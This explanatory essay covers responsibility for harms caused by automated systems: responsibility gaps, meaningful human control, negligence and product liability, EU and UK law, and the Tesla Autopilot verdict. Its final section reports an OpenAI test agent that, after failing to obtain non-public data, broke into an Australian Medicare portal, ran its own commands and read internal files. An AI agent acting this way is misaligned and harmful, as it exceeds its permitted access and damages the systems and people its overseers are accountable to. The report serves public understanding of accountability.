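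So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a series of failures in its design, testing and management.

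In a problem of many hands, many people are each slightly at fault, whereas in a true responsibility gap no one is. Playing a small part in a harm is not an excuse, as Kiener shows with two assassins whose bullets are fatal only in combination. Each must answer for the whole death, because a death cannot be divided. Kiener cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. People can still deserve different amounts of blame. The engineer, who saw a warning sign, probably deserves more than the data manager, who may not have known why the missing files mattered.

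The two situations can look the same from outside, since an inquiry into either may end without naming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible. That difficulty doesn't show that nobody is responsible, and it is a reason to investigate more closely. An organisation with many small failures to hide has an incentive to say that a learning system behaved unpredictably. The county should therefore have to produce dated records of who knew what before anyone accepts that explanation. If the records reveal many small faults, the county can make named people responsible for auditing the software and answering reports. If they reveal none, disciplining staff would be unjust.

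### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) want to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help recognises a reason to go out but doesn't respond to it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't their own.

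The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if the facts were different. For the ambulance software, tracking requires two things to be true:

- If a caller's life were in danger, the software would rank the call as urgent.
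- If the caller's life were not in danger, the software would not rank the call as urgent.

Both conditions have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The ambulance software relied on calm voices in much the same way, so it failed the tracking condition all year, even while its results were good.

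The county could fix this by changing the software or the conditions in which it operates. For instance, call-takers could ask everyone the same questions and give the software only the answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

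Suppose the engineer knew that the software might pick up misleading cues but assumed that responsibility had passed to the county, while the director accepted responsibility but believed, after a good year, that the software judged calls like an experienced dispatcher. Each had half of the required understanding, so the system fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and think it creates a responsibility gap. The remedy is to act before the software goes live, for example by training the director properly or giving the engineer a continuing duty to monitor it.

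Neither condition requires a person to approve each ambulance dispatch, and approving each one by reflex would not be enough. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a director knowingly told the software to neglect a poor district, the software could be under meaningful human control and the result would still be shameful.

One objection is that the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. When the software leaves a farmer waiting to reach two people in town, it responds to the director's reasons but perhaps not to the farmer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can disagree about this. The county can therefore use their condition to check whether the software follows a policy, but not whether the policy is fair.

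It is also unclear how responsive a system has to be. Calm callers probably mislead some human dispatchers too, so a very strict standard would imply that people lack control over their own decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold that varies with the setting, higher for a care robot than for a robot in a shop, but they don't say how to calculate it.

People may also want more than control. Wilson and colleagues mention three problems, of compliance, dignity and responsibility, that the philosopher Linda Eggert raises about meaningful human control. The nurse's family might object to a machine deciding how long she should wait, no matter how well the director understood the machine.

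The most serious difficulty is in the tracing condition, which requires someone to be "in the position to understand" the system. If it is enough to know that learning software sometimes picks up misleading cues, a county could satisfy the condition for almost any system by sending one manager on a course. If someone has to know that this software marks down calm callers, Matthias's problem returns, because nobody could have looked that up. A workable standard probably lies between the two, and might require a named person to know which kinds of call the engineer has not tested and to have the power to leave those calls to human dispatchers. Even that standard would have saved the nurse only if somebody had identified calls from calm callers as a kind to test.

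## Who pays and who is punished when an automated system causes harm

The nurse's family could go to court even if nobody deserved moral blame for her death. A civil court decides who pays and usually requires the family to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal court decides whom to punish and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Countries differ in the details, and many give public bodies like the county extra protection, but most offer some version of the same five routes.

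### What the family would have to prove

| Route | What someone must prove | Who pays or faces punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the harm | The careless person or organisation |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job | The employer, however careful it was |
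| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller |
| Strict liability | An activity or object that the rule names caused the harm | Whoever the rule names, such as the keeper of a car in Germany |
| Criminal law | Forbidden conduct and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind such as intention or recklessness | The offender, who may be a company |

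In a negligence claim, the family might argue that the director should have had the software tested on calm callers. They would also have to show that the delay killed her. If a prompt ambulance would have given her a 70% chance of survival, an English court would treat her as someone who would have lived, and award full damages. If the chance was 45%, the family would get nothing, because she would probably have died anyway. Some American states would instead award damages for the lost chance.

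Automation can prevent victims from suing an employer over an employee's carelessness. If a county's emergency dispatcher carelessly ranks a broken wrist ahead of chest pain, the county is liable, and the patient's family doesn't need to know how the county trained or supervised her. Software is not an employee and cannot be careless in law, so if software ranks the calls, the family must find a careless person responsible for it to win. The same wrong ranking is therefore harder to sue over, even if software makes fewer such errors than dispatchers do.

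Product liability requires a defect but not carelessness. Software that misjudges one call in 10,000 may not be defective, because it may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. Strict liability in the narrow sense requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Its supporters argue that whoever benefits from a risky activity should bear the cost of its accidents. Critics object that a county using the software would pay for every death the software caused and get no credit for the deaths it prevented, which might discourage the county from buying a safer system. Insurance can spread the cost of compensation but does not remove it.

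Criminal cases against companies are difficult because courts often look for a senior person whose state of mind they can treat as the company's own. In a large organisation, the person who knew about the fault may not be the one who decided to ignore it. It is much easier to prove that one operator was looking at a phone, as the Tempe prosecution did.

### Opaque causes, updates, suppliers and missing logs

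A real family might never learn that the ambulance software gave calm callers lower priority. To find out, they would need the recording of the call and the model as it was that day, so an expert could change the caller's tone of voice and see whether the ranking changed. If the software has updated itself since, it may now rank the same call as urgent.

Several suppliers may also be involved. One company might have transcribed the caller's speech and another built the ranking model, while the county chose the eight-minute target. Each can say its part worked as specified and the fault came from how the parts were combined.

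Many of these disputes could be resolved with logs, if the logs still exist. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but victims often have three years or more to sue. If a family takes a year to find a lawyer, the county may have lawfully deleted the records by then.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability law partly to deal with these problems. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The old law still covers earlier products, so both will be in use for years.

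Lawyers long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 product liability law. The reformed directive covers software, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

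Manufacturers could previously defend themselves by showing that a defect did not exist when they put the product on the market. *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive of the European Parliament and Council, removes this defence if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A company could not escape liability for the ambulance software just by saying that it learned to score calm callers lower after delivery.

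The directive also gives the family more companies to sue, a change that Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists among the main ones. The family can sue the maker of the whole system or the maker of a defective component, and each is liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue its importer or its representative in the EU.

To get evidence from the company, the family first has to present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The transcript of the call and the time the ambulance arrived might be enough. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence from the family in return.

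The family still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court may presume some of this. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three situations in which it must presume a defect:

- The company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of harm.
- The harm results from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If a case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

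These rules work better against a company that hides its records than against one that never made any, because a company can disclose only what it has. The AI Act could help because it classes software that prioritises emergency calls as high-risk and requires such systems to keep logs. A family could argue that failing to keep logs breaches a mandatory safety requirement and so triggers the presumption of defect. But the logging requirement starts only in December 2027, almost a year after the new liability rules begin to apply.

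Manufacturers also still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although governments may remove it. The defence seems well suited to learning software, but it ought to fail in the ambulance case because misleading cues are a well-known problem that engineers can test for.

The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for damage to property used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own. A person whose loan application a bank's software wrongly rejects therefore gets no compensation under it.

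### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these other harms. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the system's output.

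In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Some governments and companies thought the AI Act and the revised product rules were already enough. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that companies and victims would face a patchwork of national rules.

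The proposal would probably have helped the man who was refused the loan less than its title suggests. He would still have had to show that the bank broke a duty to him, and many national laws do not award damages for a careless refusal to lend. If the bank broke the GDPR, he can claim compensation under that law instead, and discrimination law often makes unequal treatment easier to prove. The proposal would have helped most where someone could prove that a company had been careless but could not show how its carelessness affected an opaque system.

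### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided fault between a distracted driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which could steer and control speed but relied on the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

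Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive, and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's third came to $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $19.5 million of that for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which is more than four-fifths of the total award against the company. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive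 damages, a higher standard of proof than for compensation but a lower one than for a criminal conviction. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Under the EU's new directive, Tesla's 33% share of the blame would have mattered much less. If a court found a car defective, the manufacturer would owe bystanders full compensation even if the driver had also caused the crash, and would have to recover the driver's share from him. European courts rarely award punitive damages, though, so Tesla might have owed $129 million in compensation instead of $243 million in total.

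Missing data nearly weakened the plaintiffs' case. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyers also challenged the extraction (Hoodline, 2026). Few families could pay for this kind of work, which is a good reason to presume a defect when a manufacturer does not produce its records.

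Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in a decision made public in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). The total would fall to about $170 million if the limit is based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, but the limit would have no effect if it is based on the victims' whole loss.

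Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. In July, a coalition led by a business lobby asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The coalition objects to the size of the punitive award and to what it sees as a new duty to fit safety features that were not standard in the industry. The second objection has some force, since a jury looking back at a death will usually find a feature that might have prevented it. But industry standards are a weak defence if every manufacturer relies on drivers to do something that people are known to do badly.

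### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

McGee's case took six years from the crash to the verdict. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a car goes on sale. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government intends the safety standard to be at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

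While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot commit an offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the authorised company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend its authorisation. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to take over. If the car asks the user to take over and allows enough time, the immunity ends when that time runs out. The length of time will be hard to set because drivers' takeover times vary widely.

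Victims have a simpler route to compensation. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective.

This arrangement would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot needed an attentive driver and so could not have qualified as self-driving. It also would not have protected the operator in Tempe, whose job was to supervise a test car. The act makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think it drives itself, which addresses one of the complaints against Tesla. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it yet.

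Britain has no comparable scheme for AI in general. A House of Commons committee listed inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress among ten weaknesses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Naming a responsible manager in advance

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, prosecutors can also charge individuals if the company withholds information from the government or gives it false information. Those individuals include a person the company nominated to answer for its safety information. British financial regulation has relied on named individuals for longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided penalties by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a document for each senior manager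 that sets out their responsibilities.

If a bank breaks the rules, its regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law Parliament originally passed would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

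A computer failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime can work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use them properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. Checking the supplier was part of his job, so the regulator avoided the usual difficulty with many suppliers. It needed to prove only that his checks were inadequate, without identifying the code that had failed.

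It is harder to establish whether naming managers changes conduct. In a review the regulators published in 2020, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Banks also faced tougher capital rules and large fines in the same period, so any improvement may have other causes. Penalties against individuals have been rare, which could mean managers take more care or cases against them are hard to prove.

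A designated manager is most likely to take more care if the role comes with the power to delay a launch, a budget for testing, and direct access to reports of faults. A manager without these is like the operator in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The threat of a penalty might make such a manager avoid learning about problems, although "reasonable steps" should include looking for them. A regulator could check the manager's actual powers when the company makes the appointment, while there is still time to change them.

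### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, software that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, broke into an Australian government website during an internal test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had given it a research question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run its own commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

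The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address for public tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

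Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said Australia would also investigate why its own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company had apologised and promised an Australian task force. A week later, OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

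At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Altman had not known about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others in the company had. Kwon agreed that the way people inside the company found out could have been much better. A rule like the one for British banks would have required a named executive to make sure such news reached the right people. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to report a breach, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

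No published account up to early December mentions a fine or a criminal charge. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news article, the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a formal report does not establish that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer journalists who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

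A prosecution would be difficult. The main Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. Software has no intentions that the law recognises, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute a state of mind to a company through its managers or its culture, but they would need evidence that the company tolerated such behaviour. A claim for damages would achieve little, since nobody was hurt and the government's main loss was probably the cost of its investigation.

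The government's review of the incident therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain already uses this approach for bribery and fraud by a company's staff. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, and the trial would examine the company's precautions and, for example, why it tested an agent with fewer safeguards on the open internet. Much would depend on what courts consider reasonable, which is uncertain because developers are still working out how to contain the technology.

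On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though the review recommended only that it consider this offence. The government also promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

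The parliamentary inquiry's final report recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise companies using the incident reports they compel them to file, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company on other evidence. In the Medicare case, that evidence might have been hard to find, because the government had not noticed the breach until OpenAI reported it. But OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing its own records, and a company that expected a fine for whatever it found would have less reason to look.
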